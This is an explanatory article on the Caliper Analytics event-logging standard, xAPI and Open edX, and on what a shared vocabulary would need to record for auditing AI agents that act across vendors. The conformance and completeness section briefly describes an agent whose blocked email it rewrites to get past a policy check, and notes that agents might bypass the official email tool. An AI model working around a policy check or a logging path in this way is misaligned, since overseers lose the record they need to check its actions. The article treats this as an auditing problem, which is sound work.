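# Caliper-style event logging for AI agents: what an open vocabulary for recording actions across vendors could and could not capture

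## Event logs, shared vocabularies and what an audit asks

Caliper Analytics is an open standard from the education-technology consortium 1EdTech. Learning products from different vendors use it to report what learners do as events, each with an actor, an action and an object. An open vocabulary for AI agents could follow the same model, but it would have the harder job of recording actions, tool calls and decisions well enough for someone to audit a deployment built from several vendors' parts.

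*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a log as a set of entries, each with information about one event, and an event as "an observable occurrence in a computing asset". In Caliper and similar standards, an event is the record itself, a structured statement that something happened at a stated time, usually naming who did what to what. From here on, "event" means this kind of record.

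A single event is rarely much use on its own. Process mining, which uses logs to reconstruct how organisations really work, assumes that each event refers to an activity (a defined step) and to a case (one run of the process, such as one customer's order). Without the link to a case, an analyst can't tell which steps belong together. The IEEE Task Force on Process Mining's *Process Mining Manifesto* (2011) adds that logs may hold the person or device that acted, the time, and data such as the size of the order.

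### How an AI agent acts, and who keeps the records

An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that chooses and takes actions through software tools. The model only produces output. The software around it supplies the tools, holds the passwords and decides whether a proposed action runs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this software the harness.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential information.

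In rough outline, the agent's harness assembles a context from the standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, the results of earlier steps and a description of each available tool. It then sends the context to the model, a step known as a model call. The model returns either text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, for instance to look up one customer's file. The harness checks the tool call against its permissions, runs the tool and adds the result to the context for the next model call. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

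A single party that controls the harness can log nearly all of this. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research framework that records the system prompt, the complete context before each model call, the request as sent, every tool definition and tool call, and each change to the agent's memory and files. A researcher can then read what the agent had in its context at any step instead of inferring it from the final output. Engineers call the record of one timed step a span and the linked set of spans for one task a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, uses both terms.

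Commercial deployments split that view across several firms. Suppose the company rents its model from one firm, its agent from a second and its email service from a third. The agent might reach the email service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. That one email would then leave records in four places.

The model provider has the requests and replies, and is the only party that can be sure which model ran. This matters because the name a customer requests may not refer to a fixed model; TRACE records both the requested name and the name the provider reports. The agent's developer, if it hosts the harness, has the assembled context, the tool calls and the retries. The email operator has an authenticated request to send a message and any reply from the receiving server, but none of the conversation that led to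 the request. The company should be able to establish who asked for the email, what policy applied and who approved the agent for this work, though much of that may never have been logged.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) work through an invented but realistic case of this last problem in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. A bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards a product that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the model was serving customers that day, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the release and whether anyone deployed an emergency fix. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads. In their second case, which involves a hospital's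 note-writing assistant, an outside vendor also holds part of the evidence.

The record also breaks up when people copy an agent's output into reports and support tickets without the details of how the agent produced it. The same happens when an agent delegates a task, with some authority to carry it out, to another agent, which may belong to a different vendor with a separate log.

### Transport, syntax and semantics

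Joining these records requires the parties to agree at three levels, which ISO/IEC's *Internet of things (IoT)* (2019), an international standard about connected devices, defines in general terms. Transport interoperability means the systems share a communication infrastructure, so the record arrives. Syntactic interoperability means the receiving system can recognise the format and parse the record into fields. Semantic interoperability means both sides interpret the contents of those fields in the same way. The standard adds two more levels, behaviour and policy, and warns that everything from semantics upwards can be "a significantly bigger challenge than the bits and bytes".

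*The Promise of Learning Data Interoperability* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2017), by three university technology managers, gives the example of systems that record lectures for students to watch later. When a student clicks to start a video, one system might log the click as "play", another as "playInit" and a third as "startVid". All three records can be well formed and reach the same database, but an analyst who wants to know how many students started the lecture must still find out that the labels stand for the same act. The article calls this merging work tedious, complex and error-prone. An analyst could wrongly treat "playInit" as a click if it actually means that the player has finished loading. The count would then include students who opened the page and left without starting the video, and a parser would not detect the mistake.

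The same problem arises with AI agents, but more is at stake. One email tool might log "sent" when it places a message in a queue, while another might log it only when the recipient's server accepts the message. An auditor who reads both as "the customer received this" will sometimes be wrong.

The usual remedy is an event vocabulary, an agreed list of event types, actions and fields with a definition of each. Large vocabularies are divided into profiles, each covering one kind of activity with its own permitted events and actions. They normally include extension fields, where a vendor may add data that the standard does not define. These fields keep a standard usable while it is unfinished, but two vendors can fill them with private labels, which recreates the original problem. The EDUCAUSE managers saw this risk in both Caliper and xAPI, an older education standard. Both let implementers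 define key elements of a profile for themselves, which the managers thought was better than ignoring the standard but likely to produce conflicting data later.

Learning researchers often "just want the data", according to EDUCAUSE Review. They are used to cleaning it themselves and doubt that ambitious attempts to standardize its meaning will work. That approach is reasonable for a research project but suits an audit much less well, because an auditor who translates a vendor's labels after the fact is guessing at their meaning, and the vendor can dispute the guess.

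### Debugging, monitoring and auditing

How much agreement a log needs depends on who will read it and when. A developer debugging a failure wants to reproduce it. Developers know their own system, so they can work with cryptic labels, and they can often add more logging and run the system again, so a gap in the log delays them by an afternoon. Many logs began as debugging aids. According to the IEEE Task Force on Process Mining, Philips Healthcare's medical devices recorded events simply because programmers had put print statements in the code.

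Monitoring happens while the system runs. An operator watches for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in refused tool calls, and needs signals that arrive quickly and can be compared from one hour to the next. A sample may be enough, since an operator who sees one call in ten will still notice an outage. Scarfone and Souppaya consider continuous monitoring useful for finding incidents, policy violations and fraud shortly after they occur, and list auditing and forensic analysis as separate uses of logs.

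An audit starts after the event, often because of a complaint, and often involves an outsider. The auditor asks whether a particular action was permissible and who must answer for it. The auditor cannot rerun an email that has already been sent, a log that samples one call in ten is useless if it omits the disputed call, and the party that wrote the log may have an interest in what the auditor concludes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging, which emits events for people to read when they debug, from audit, which is "the structured emission of evidence for adjudication". On that view, audit records need four properties, none of which comes from tagging an ordinary log stream "for compliance": one schema across the whole system, completeness that the architecture guarantees without relying on each developer's diligence,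 protection against undetected changes, and enough structure to reconstruct events when part of the evidence is missing.

Public documents on agents describe debugging tools far more often than controls on what an agent may do. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents on systems that act through tools. Of these, 37 clearly showed traces or similar monitoring, but only 17 made clear what the agent had authority to do, and only 6 clearly placed a check before a consequential action. These figures are weak evidence of how common such controls are, because the researchers chose the documents for their detail, one person did most of the coding, and a product may have controls that its documents omit. The figures are consistent with the paper's observation that a tool history may show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised the recipient,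 which policy permitted the message or whether it contained private data.

### The audit questions

An auditor of an agent deployment typically needs to answer seven questions. The right-hand column gives the evidence that would answer each one for the disputed email.

| Question | Evidence in the case of the email |
|---|---|
| What was done? | The tool call with its arguments: recipient, full text, attachments |
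| By which agent and version? | The agent's identifier and configuration, and the model that answered each call |
| On whose authority? | The employee's request, and the permission that covered this recipient |
| Under which rule? | The version of the data-handling policy in force, and the result of any check against it |
| For what reason? | The context before the call, and any reasoning that the model wrote out |
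| With what effect? | The receiving server's answer, and what information reached whom |
| Is anything missing? | Some account of the agent's actions that does not depend on the log itself |

Ordinary security practice requires less. NIST's control on the content of audit records, as restated on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, requires six things: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things associated with it. "Email sent, 14:02, mail server, agent 7, success, employee's account" would arguably satisfy all six. This record gives an outline answer to the first question and partial answers to the second and sixth. It omits the authority, rule and reason behind the action. Because the control covers the content of each record, meeting it would not reveal that a record is missing.

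Nian and colleagues state formally how omitting a field can make a rule impossible to audit. Suppose an auditor can check a rule π mechanically, using a certain set of fields. If even one of those fields is absent from every record that could bear on the rule, then the result for the log L is π(L) = ⊥, or "undecidable", meaning the auditor can conclude neither that the system complied nor that it broke the rule. For example, a company might require a person to approve any email containing customer data. If the log has no approval field and no approval events, the auditor cannot tell from it whether anyone approved a particular email, however many emails it records. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but it is important for a shared vocabulary because whoever chooses the mandatory fields also chooses, well before any incident, which rules an auditor will be able to check.

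A log is least able to settle why an agent acted as it did. Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. An auditor may have the full context that preceded the email, including a customer's file and a badly worded instruction, and still have to judge which part of it led to the disclosure.

### Conformance, fidelity and completeness

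A log can be right or wrong in three ways, and people can easily mistake a check of one for a check of the others.

A record conforms to a standard when it follows the standard's format and rules. If the standard requires an actor, an action, an object and a time, the event "agent 7 sent message 52 at 14:02" conforms. A validator will accept it even if the message was never sent.

Fidelity is a record's agreement with what happened. Suppose the harness writes "sent" as soon as it hands the message over, and the mail service rejects the message a second later. The event conforms and is false. (Nian and colleagues use "record fidelity" more narrowly, for the share of required fields that survive in a record. A log that notes a database call but leaves out the query and the returned data does badly on their measure, even if everything in it is true.)

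Completeness means that every action in scope has a record. In a variant of the email case from the same paper, the agent first tried to send a different email and a policy check blocked it. The agent then changed the text, and a person approved the second attempt. A log with only the final email could be accurate in every field, yet the auditor could not tell whether the run was clean or the agent had worked around the policy. The paper's measure of coverage has a related weakness, because it does not distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred but was not recorded. The paper treats this as an open problem and suggests explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

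The IEEE Task Force on Process Mining graded logs on five levels, using much the same properties. Handwritten trails are at the lowest level. At the second level, people can bypass the recording system, as an agent could if it were able to send email from a command line as well as through the official email tool. The Philips logs reached the third level, where the recorded behaviour matched reality but nobody had systematically assigned meanings to the events or ensured coverage. Only the top level requires every event and attribute to have a clear meaning.

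Tamper evidence is a separate property of a log that makes later changes to it detectable. A common method is the hash chain, in which each entry includes a short digest computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the links that follow. Ojewale and colleagues note that a successful check shows only that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log". The check would not detect that the harness had recorded a rejected email as sent, or had never recorded the email at all.

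## How Caliper describes learner activity across vendors

1EdTech's *Caliper Analytics 1.2 Specification* (2020) makes the case for the standard with the example of an instructor who uses three vendors' products. She posts video assignments on one vendor's platform, holds class discussions on another's and runs the course in a third vendor's learning management system (LMS), the software that handles class lists, assignments and marks. She wants to compare what her students watched with the questions they later asked, so she needs records of the same students from two vendors. The vendors may not have collected those records. If they did, she still has to find out who owns them, whether privacy rules allow her to use them, and how to retrieve and combine them.

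Caliper mainly helps universities retrieve and combine learner activity data from different vendors. It gives vendors a common vocabulary for events and a standard way to send them to a data store the university chooses. The university and its vendors still have to settle questions of ownership and permission.

### Versions and present use

1EdTech was called IMS Global when it began work on Caliper, according to the Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Caliper Analytics®* (2025). *IMS Global Grants First Caliper Analytics Certifications* (Kelly, 2015) reported on 22 October 2015 that developers could already download version 1.0 and code in six programming languages. Anthony Whyte, who co-chaired the Caliper working group, later wrote in EDUCAUSE Review that version 1.0 was released in November 2015. Version 1.1 followed in February 2018. Campus Technology's *IMS Global Updates Caliper Analytics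 Standard* (2018) quotes the consortium's promise that institutions could produce "a complete record of learning activity, not just outcomes".

The title page of version 1.2 is dated 27 March 2020, but its revision history dates the first draft to October of that year. A successor was at a very early stage in 2025. 1EdTech's *Technical Standards & Programs* lists inviting members to start work on a charter for a new version as an objective for the first quarter.

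Vendors don't always adopt the newest version of Caliper. Instructure's learning management system, Canvas, still sends version 1.1 events, according to Instructure's *Caliper*, and customers can choose Canvas's own format instead. Caliper is also used with AI tools for students. *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026), from AI-ALOE, a US research institute on AI in adult and online education, describes a data pipeline at Georgia Tech that maps events from AI teaching tools to Caliper. Experiments in courses with 500 and 150 students were to test whether the pipeline could capture a full semester of events.

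1EdTech's newer AI project builds on the Model Context Protocol. THE Journal's *1EdTech Announces K-20 Collaboration to Shape Responsible AI in Education* (2025) describes the project's aim as giving AI tools educational context to improve their results. This is a different task from recording what those tools do.

### The parts of an event

1EdTech defines an event as a relationship between an actor and an object that arises when the actor does something purposeful at a particular moment. Suppose a student pauses a recorded lecture. In version 1.2, the video platform could describe it like this (the identifiers are invented, and a placeholder stands in for the web address on the first line):

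```json
{
  "@context": "<address of the Caliper 1.2 context document>",
  "id": "urn:uuid:5b0c6e1a-3f4d-4c8e-9a72-1d6f0e8b2c35",
  "type": "MediaEvent",
  "profile": "MediaProfile",
  "actor": { "id": "urn:example:student:27", "type": "Person" },
  "action": "Paused",
  "object": {
    "id": "urn:example:lecture:4",
    "type": "VideoObject",
    "name": "Lecture 4"
  },
  "target": {
    "id": "urn:example:lecture:4:position:754",
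    "type": "MediaLocation",
    "currentTime": "PT12M34S"
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-10-05T14:02:11.000Z",
  "edApp": "urn:example:video-platform",
  "group": "urn:example:course:statistics-101",
  "session": "urn:example:session:9913"
}
```

In English, student 27 paused Lecture 4 at 12 minutes and 34 seconds, just after 14:02 on 5 October 2026, while using the video platform for Statistics 101.

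Every event must have six properties. The `id` is a unique identifier for the event itself, which lets a receiver discard a second copy. The `type` states what kind of event it is. `actor`, `action` and `object` record who did what to what, and `eventTime` records when it happened, in universal time and to the millisecond. (The `@context` line, which every transmitted event also needs, belongs to the data format.)

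The other properties are optional. The `target` is a particular place within the object, here a position in the video. `edApp` identifies the application, `group` the course or other group, and `session` the student's current log-in. `generated` identifies something the action produced, such as a note that a student attaches to a page, and `membership` describes the actor's role in the group. Two vendors can therefore send conforming events about the same click, one with the course and session and the other with neither, and an analyst who needs the course can use only the first.

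Caliper calls people, courses, videos and software "entities". An event can describe an entity in a small block with at least an identifier and a type, like the student above, or give only the identifier, like the course. The short form saves space but gives a receiver less to check. 1EdTech's *Caliper Analytics 1.2 Implementation Guide* (2020) mistakenly presents a short event as "equivalent" to a longer one with the same event identifier. In the long version a student views a reading, but in the short version the same student subscribes to a forum. Both are well formed, so a format check on either one would miss the error.

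### Actions and what they mean

Each event can have only one `action`, which must come from a list of about eighty past-tense verbs, such as Submitted, Highlighted and Searched. Each verb has a short definition and a dictionary gloss, usually from WordNet, a lexical database at Princeton University.

The list solves the labelling problem from the lecture-recording example, since all three systems would log the click as Started. But Caliper defines Started only as the beginning of some process or task. The definition doesn't specify whether a platform should send the event when the student clicks or when the video begins to play, so two vendors can both use Started correctly but record different moments.

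Some of the definitions imply more than software can observe. Viewed means that someone "examined or studied" something, and its gloss is "look at carefully", but an LMS can usually confirm only that it delivered a page to a browser. Other glosses don't fit the actions they describe. ForwardedTo appears among the video actions, presumably for skipping ahead, but its gloss describes sending something onward from an intermediate post. Resumed and Restarted share the gloss "take up or begin anew", although 1EdTech's own definitions separate continuing from starting again. A developer who relied on the glosses could easily confuse the two.

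### Profiles limit the combinations

Version 1.2 has 21 specific event types besides the generic one. Each type permits only certain actors, actions and objects. The implementation guide groups the types into 15 profiles, and 1EdTech's *Caliper Analytics®*, the consortium's current page on the standard, adds a sixteenth for libraries. A vendor implements only the ones it needs. These rows come from five of the profiles:

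| Profile | Event type | Actor | Action | Object | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | AnnotationEvent | Person | Highlighted | DigitalResource | HighlightAnnotation |
| Assessment | AssessmentEvent | Person | Submitted | Assessment | Attempt |
| Forum | MessageEvent | Person | Posted | Message | – |
| Grading | GradeEvent | Agent (a person or software, for example) | Graded | Attempt | Score |
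| Session | SessionEvent | SoftwareApplication | TimedOut | Session | – |

A validator can use these rows to reject invalid events, such as a student "highlighting" a log-in session. Profiles also contain rules that define terms more precisely than the dictionary glosses do. In the Assessment Profile, starting a quiz for the first time sets the attempt count to 1. Pausing and resuming don't change the count, and restarting adds 1. If two vendors follow these rules, an instructor can compare attempts across their quizzes.

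Some event types appear in several profiles. A student can view a page, a forum thread or a test question, and all three produce a ViewEvent. The receiver uses the `profile` property to determine which set of rules applies. 1EdTech recommends including the property but leaves it optional so that older products remain compatible.

### Tying terms to published definitions

The `@context` line in the example points to a document that maps each Caliper term to a web identifier in a published vocabulary. The technique comes from JSON-LD, a version of the JSON data format that lets records link to definitions and other data. In plain JSON, two vendors could use "Posted" for different things. The context document lets software establish that both mean the "Posted" on 1EdTech's list. Whyte argued in EDUCAUSE Review that the profiles supply the common terms and JSON-LD conveys their meaning.

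Vendors can add context documents that define their own terms, but they must list Caliper's last. JSON-LD software gives priority to the most recent definition of a term, so this order prevents a vendor from redefining a Caliper term such as "Posted".

Few products seem to depend on these linked-data features in practice. Developers can treat events as ordinary JSON, and 1EdTech says in the implementation guide that "most implementations will not" use the benefits of JSON-LD. Events from those products have a shared meaning only if developers interpret the specification in the same way. The specification also has a small inconsistency that would affect software that follows the links. The identifier for Posted begins with "http" in one example and "https" in the list of actions, and linked-data software treats those as two different terms. Because the definitions are written in English, a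 program can confirm that two vendors chose the same term but not that they applied it to the same behaviour.

### The sensor, the envelope and delivery

A sensor is software inside a learning product that builds events and sends them in an envelope, a JSON structure with four properties: the sensor's identifier, the time of sending, the Caliper version and the data. The data is a list of one or more events, and it may include separate descriptions of people or courses so that the events can refer to them by identifier. Vendors may not add properties to the envelope.

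A sensor can send an event long after it happened. In one of 1EdTech's examples, a student starts a quiz at 10:15 and the sensor sends the event at 11:05. In another example in the specification, a student submits a quiz at 10:25, but the attempt is recorded as ending at 10:55. Both times are in the correct format, so an analyst who received that event would have to guess which one was wrong.

The sensor sends the envelope in an encrypted HTTP POST request to the receiver's address, called an endpoint. The request normally includes a bearer token, a secret string that the receiver has issued to the sender. Anyone who holds the token can send events. The specification only recommends this delivery method, but certification supports no other.

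The endpoint replies with a status code. A code beginning with 2 means that it received the message, though it may only have queued it. It returns 400 if the envelope is missing or malformed, 401 if authorisation fails and 422 if it does not support that version of Caliper. 1EdTech cautions that some sensors may lack sophisticated error handling, so a sensor might never resend an envelope that the endpoint refused.

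The token protects the delivery of an event but adds nothing to the event itself. Caliper defines no signature or hash chain, so any evidence of tampering has to come from the store that keeps the events. Canvas can sign the events it sends, but this feature is not part of Caliper. Instructure (2026) announced that signed messages would carry the content type "application/jwt" from 13 July 2026, but Caliper 1.2 requires "application/json" and treats anything else as unsupported.

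### Software as the actor

In most profiles, the actor is expected to be a person, but when a program marks a quiz, 1EdTech requires the event to name the program as the actor. In the specification's example, version 2 of an autograder gives a student 10 points out of 15. The autograder is the actor, the student's attempt is the object, and the score is the generated entity.

This is the closest Caliper comes to an event about an AI agent, but it records little detail. The autograder's version number is optional, and the standard event has no property for who set up the autograder, whom it acts for, or which marking scheme it applied.

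Identifying who acted can also be harder than the format suggests. Canvas names itself as the actor when it marks a quiz automatically. Instructure acknowledged in *Update to Calipher events, effective Oct 12* (2020) that, for a time, Canvas also named itself as the actor for some things that people had done. The corrected software infers the actor from the data accompanying the event, and attributes the event to a person if there is both user data and data about a web request. When it can tell that a person acted but not which person, it records a Person with the identifier 0.

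### Matching a platform's record with a tool's

Universities connect outside tools to an LMS through Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI), another 1EdTech standard. Caliper has two profiles for recording the use of these tools, and they differ in which system reports the activity.

With the Tool Launch Profile, the LMS reports that a student opened a tool or returned from it. One sensor in the LMS covers every tool, but it cannot record what the student did inside the tool. With the Tool Use Profile, the tool reports that a student used it, so each tool needs its own sensor. Each vendor decides what counts as use. One might count any visit longer than a few seconds, and another might count a visit only once the student answers a question. The tool can also report totals such as minutes on task, which 1EdTech defines as "active time" without explaining how to tell whether a student is active.

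A university that collects both kinds of record can roughly check each against the other. If the LMS logs a launch but the tool logs nothing, the student may have closed the page at once, the visit may not have met the vendor's definition of use, or the tool's sensor may have failed. If the tool logs use without a launch, the student may have reached it by another route, or the LMS may have missed the launch. An analyst needs both logs to notice the mismatch, and must then investigate to learn which explanation is right.

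To match the records, the LMS can pass a session identifier to the tool at launch, and the tool copies it into its own events under `federatedSession`. If the video platform and the discussion service both did this, the instructor could connect a student's viewing with that student's questions. Caliper requires the LMS to include the identifier in every launch event but only recommends that tools include it in their events. Even when all of them do, the identifier shows that two events belong to the same session, but not that one led to the other.

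Vendors may identify the same student by different account names. Caliper lets a sensor list an entity's other identifiers, such as a student-records number or an email address. When records share no identifier, 1EdTech advises the receiving institution to keep its own tables mapping one vendor's identifiers to another's.

### Activities that the vocabulary does not cover

Vendors have three ways to record something that no profile describes. The quickest is the General Profile, which accepts any actor and any object. The vendor still has to choose an action from the official list, and the receiver gets none of the rules that make the specific event types comparable.

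Extension fields offer more freedom, because the vendor chooses both the names and the values and can attach them to any event or entity. 1EdTech suggests prefixing each field name with the vendor's name to avoid clashes, and says that sender and receiver must agree on what the fields mean. Canvas uses extensions for data such as the sender's network address, the browser and the identifier of the web request. Canvas also has a "masquerade" feature that lets an administrator act as another user, and it fills the extension field `real_user_id` only when someone is using that feature. A receiver that ignores Canvas's extensions could attribute an administrator's action to a student.

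The slowest way is to write a new profile, which 1EdTech can publish without releasing a new version of Caliper. 1EdTech's *Caliper Analytics® Library Use Profile* (2020) added event types for visiting a library, using its resources and attending its activities, and two actions, Accessed and Attended. It also has an unusual optional field for the evidence behind an event. A library might record that a student "used" the building because the student swiped a card, reserved a room or connected to the wifi. With this field, an analyst can treat a wifi connection, which might come from someone passing through, as weaker evidence than a swiped card. But the field takes free text, which 1EdTech calls a "non-standardized description", so one library can write "wifi" and another "wireless network".

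### What certification checks

1EdTech certifies products one profile at a time. According to its *How to Certify Caliper Analytics v1.1*, the vendor receives the address of a test endpoint and a bearer token, then sends messages from its product. A web page shows which events and actions the test service has processed successfully and lists any errors. The certificate applies to one version of Caliper, and the vendor has to repeat the test every year. 1EdTech's *Caliper Analytics® Certification Process* adds that staff review the results by hand.

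Buyers therefore need to ask which profiles a product has passed. A video platform certified only for the Session Profile has shown that it can report log-ins, which would not help an instructor who wants to know what students watched. 1EdTech's sample wording for purchasing documents requires vendors to prove certification in the profiles relevant to the institution's application.

The certification test leaves several things unchecked. It checks only the syntax of extension fields, so Canvas could fill `real_user_id` with the wrong person and still pass. 1EdTech certifies only products that send events, so nobody checks whether an analytics product interprets Restarted correctly or keeps everything it receives. Because the vendor triggers the test messages itself, a pass shows that the product can produce valid events, but not that it sends one every time a student does something.

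### Delivery, order and completeness

According to 1EdTech's implementation guide, Caliper is an analytics standard and is generally a poor fit for uses that need firm guarantees of timeliness or completeness. The specification does not guarantee when an event will arrive. Events have no order and may arrive late or in batches. Organisations that want to treat events as transactions have to agree on extra requirements, and they can't assume that a certified product meets them. Caliper therefore does not guarantee the "complete record" described in the 2018 announcement.

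A receiver can order events by `eventTime` if the vendors' clocks agree. Missing events are harder to detect because neither the event nor the envelope has a sequence number, so the receiver cannot distinguish an hour without activity from a lost envelope. In October 2025, for example, an outage at Amazon's cloud service disrupted Canvas and its live feed of Caliper events to Unizin, a university consortium that runs a shared data platform. As the service recovered, Unizin (2025) reported that events were arriving at a rate typical of normal operations. This was good evidence that the feed was working again, but Unizin could not tell from the rate whether every event from the outage eventually arrived.

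Lost or late events hardly matter for much of learning analytics. If a few views go missing at random in a course of 500 students, the instructor will still see which lecture the students skipped. But one lost or late event could change a student's official grade, and 1EdTech recommends its other standards for exchanging grades. An audit of an AI agent is similarly sensitive to lost or late events, because it usually concerns a single disputed action.

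## What Caliper and xAPI data looked like in use

Two weeks of activity in one large institution's LMS produced 10 million Caliper records. In *Creating Data for Learning Analytics Ecosystems* (2020), Kitto, Whitmer and colleagues report that 76.3% of them were "view" events, and the stream did not indicate what type of thing the student had viewed. Another 11.5% described activity by the system itself. The paper puts the remainder at less than 10%, although its two percentages leave 12.2%, or about 1.2 million records.

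Opening a quiz question and opening a reading both produce a "view", so an instructor couldn't tell from the event stream alone whether a student had prepared for the quiz or only taken it. Somebody would first have to look up each object's identifier in the LMS's own records.

This evidence comes from one unnamed institution, and the source is a position paper of the Society for Learning Analytics Research, not a survey. But its four authors had worked in the field. Aaron Silvers helped create xAPI, the older rival to Caliper, and John Whitmer had led data science teams at Blackboard, which makes an LMS. The four write that they have seen many xAPI streams with the same weakness, though they give no figures for those.

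### Valid events with little in them

1EdTech's certification tests whether a product can send correctly formatted events, and a stream like this one could pass. Kitto and colleagues point out that the tests do not compare an event with the activity that should have produced it. They think this comparison would be hard to automate because it requires interpreting the activity.

Part of that check is easier than they suggest. A tester could open twenty pages, submit two quizzes and see whether twenty views and two submissions arrive. This would expose missing events and events that nobody caused. It would not settle whether opening a page for two seconds counts as viewing it. It also would not have caught the main fault in the 10 million records, which is that they omitted what an instructor needed to know, even though the views they recorded may all have happened.

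Much of the missing information belongs in fields that the standards make optional. Many vendors implement only the required fields, which is enough to claim conformance. Canvas's live data has a field for the course or group an item belongs to, but Kitto and colleagues found it often empty, so an event about a wiki page could arrive without its course. Other products omit an object's readable name, so a dashboard shows a web address instead of "Psychology 101".

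Other vendors add fields of their own. Their customers get better data immediately, but each vendor adds different ones. One might record a "logout" with the time it happened, and another an "end session" with the length of the session. To compare the two, an analyst has to find the login that matches each logout and subtract its time. Kitto and colleagues argue that an institution that must decode every stream separately is no better off than without a standard.

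Even well-formed events are hard to combine when vendors identify the same user differently. Instructors often want to know whether students who watched a video did better on the quiz. If the video and quiz come from different vendors, the institution can't answer that without matching the two vendors' accounts.

### xAPI and its open list of verbs

xAPI, short for Experience API, comes from the Advanced Distributed Learning (ADL) Initiative, a US government programme for training technology. IEEE, an engineering standards body, adopted version 2.0 as a formal standard in 2023. An xAPI record, called a statement, has an actor, a verb and an object, much like a Caliper event, with optional sections for the result and the context. Products send their statements to a database called a learning record store. xAPI is meant to cover almost any experience, including a session in a flight simulator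 or a physical task away from a computer.

xAPI differs most from Caliper in who chooses the verbs. Caliper's actions come from 1EdTech's closed list. xAPI also had core verbs until ADL removed them in version 0.95, according to ADL Initiative's *Vocabulary Considerations for the Experience API (xAPI)* (2015). Since then, communities with a shared interest, such as makers of video players, have been expected to define their own verbs, which they now publish in profiles. A vendor can still invent a verb alone, but ADL recommends using a community's.

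This makes xAPI easier to extend. A vendor with a new kind of activity doesn't have to wait for 1EdTech to approve an action, or record the activity under one that doesn't fit. But the receiver may get verbs that its software doesn't recognize. The ADL Initiative warned in 2015 that xAPI was at high risk of producing "inadvertent vocabulary data silos". Communities had begun serious work on shared vocabularies only a few months earlier.

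xAPI also has some features that an auditor would miss in Caliper. 1EdTech's *Initial xAPI/Caliper Comparison*, written in 2016, notes that a sender can sign a statement, and that a learning record store must keep an "authority" for each one, meaning the person or system that asserts it is true. A false statement can have a valid signature and a named authority, but at least the auditor knows whom to ask. xAPI also defines how to read records back out of the store, whereas Caliper covers only sending them in.

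### One video, two valid records

Video should be an easy case because instructors everywhere ask much the same questions: which videos students watch most, whether they reach the end, and which parts they replay. Kitto and colleagues compare two xAPI statements that a university might receive about a student watching a video. One comes from Kaltura, a commercial video platform, and the other from "BestPractice", an invented product that follows the xAPI community's published video profile.

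Both statements are valid, but one uses the verb "viewed" and the other "completed". Only the BestPractice statement includes a time, so an analyst checking whether the student watched the video before the quiz has to find Kaltura's time elsewhere. The Kaltura statement also omits the video's length. Other Kaltura examples give the student's progress as a percentage, but 40% could mean minute 4 of a ten-minute clip or minute 24 of an hour-long lecture. The two statements also record different data about the class or activity the video belonged to, and neither names it in readable text.

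An analyst could treat both verbs as "watched". That might give a fair count of the students who opened a video, but it would overcount those who finished if "viewed" includes people who left after a minute. Kaltura's examples also include "played" and "watched" events, and Kitto and colleagues ask whether the platform's verbs describe different things.

The published *xAPI Video Profile v1.0* would remove some of this doubt. It requires one "initialized" statement at the start of a session, once the video has loaded, and uses "played" for when the person starts to experience the recording. In the lecture-recording example, an analyst needed this distinction to tell "playInit" from a click. But vendors don't have to follow the profile, and some sellers of learning record stores even advertise how well their products handle popular formats that don't follow it.

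Even data that followed the profile would not show why the instructor had assigned the video, because neither standard captured that. If half the class skipped a clip, she should worry if it explained the assignment, but much less if it was optional. An audit of an AI agent can have the same problem when the log includes the agent's action but not the purpose of the task.

### Translating between the standards

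A university that receives both kinds of record might try to convert one into the other. Kitto and colleagues describe problems in both directions.

xAPI has no specific place for much of what a Caliper event contains, so a converter has to put it in extension fields in the result and context sections. The new statement is valid and the information is still there. But an extension field can hold anything, so general xAPI software has no agreed way to interpret it. In the other direction, many xAPI statements describe activities that no Caliper profile covers. Caliper's General Profile could accept some of them, but only where one of the listed actions fits.

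Open edX, an open-source platform for online courses, shows how such choices work out in real software, because it converts its own internal events into both formats. These rows come from Open edX's *Caliper Mapping*, with a mistake that a reader of each event could easily make:

| What happens in Open edX | Caliper action | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A video loads | Started | The student began to watch |
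| A video plays | Resumed | The student had already watched part of it |
| The transcript appears | EnabledClosedCaptioning | The student turned on captions |
| The student skips to another point | JumpedTo | The position given is where the student landed (it is where the student left) |
| The server marks an answer | Graded | The student did the marking |

Suppose 100 students open a lecture page and 60 of them press play. Open edX would send 100 Started events, while a platform that sends Started when the student presses play would send 60. Caliper's loose definition of Started arguably allows both. An instructor who compared the two platforms would conclude that the Open edX lecture was much more popular.

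The error in the last row is worse. The event names the student as the actor who did the grading and, under the same identifier, as the person whose attempt was scored. Under 1EdTech's rules, a program that marks a quiz should be recorded as the actor. A validator would not flag this event, because people can grade attempts too. The equivalent mistake in an agent's log would attribute an action the agent chose to the employee who made the request.

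Open edX's *Implementing the ADL Video Profile* notes that the xAPI video profile has no specific support for showing a transcript, and proposes using the profile's general verb "interacted", with the details in extension fields. Caliper's closed list led Open edX to record a specific action that was wrong, whereas "interacted" is vague but accurate. An auditor would probably prefer the vague record, because it would at least prompt them to ask what happened.

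Some gaps come from how a platform implements the standards rather than from their vocabulary. Open edX's *Supported Events* lists 18 forum events and 6 exam events that have xAPI versions but no Caliper version. Caliper has a Forum Profile, but nobody seems to have written the Caliper versions. Open edX's *xAPI Events* describes the xAPI function as off by default, and an institution has to install a plugin before it gets any xAPI data.

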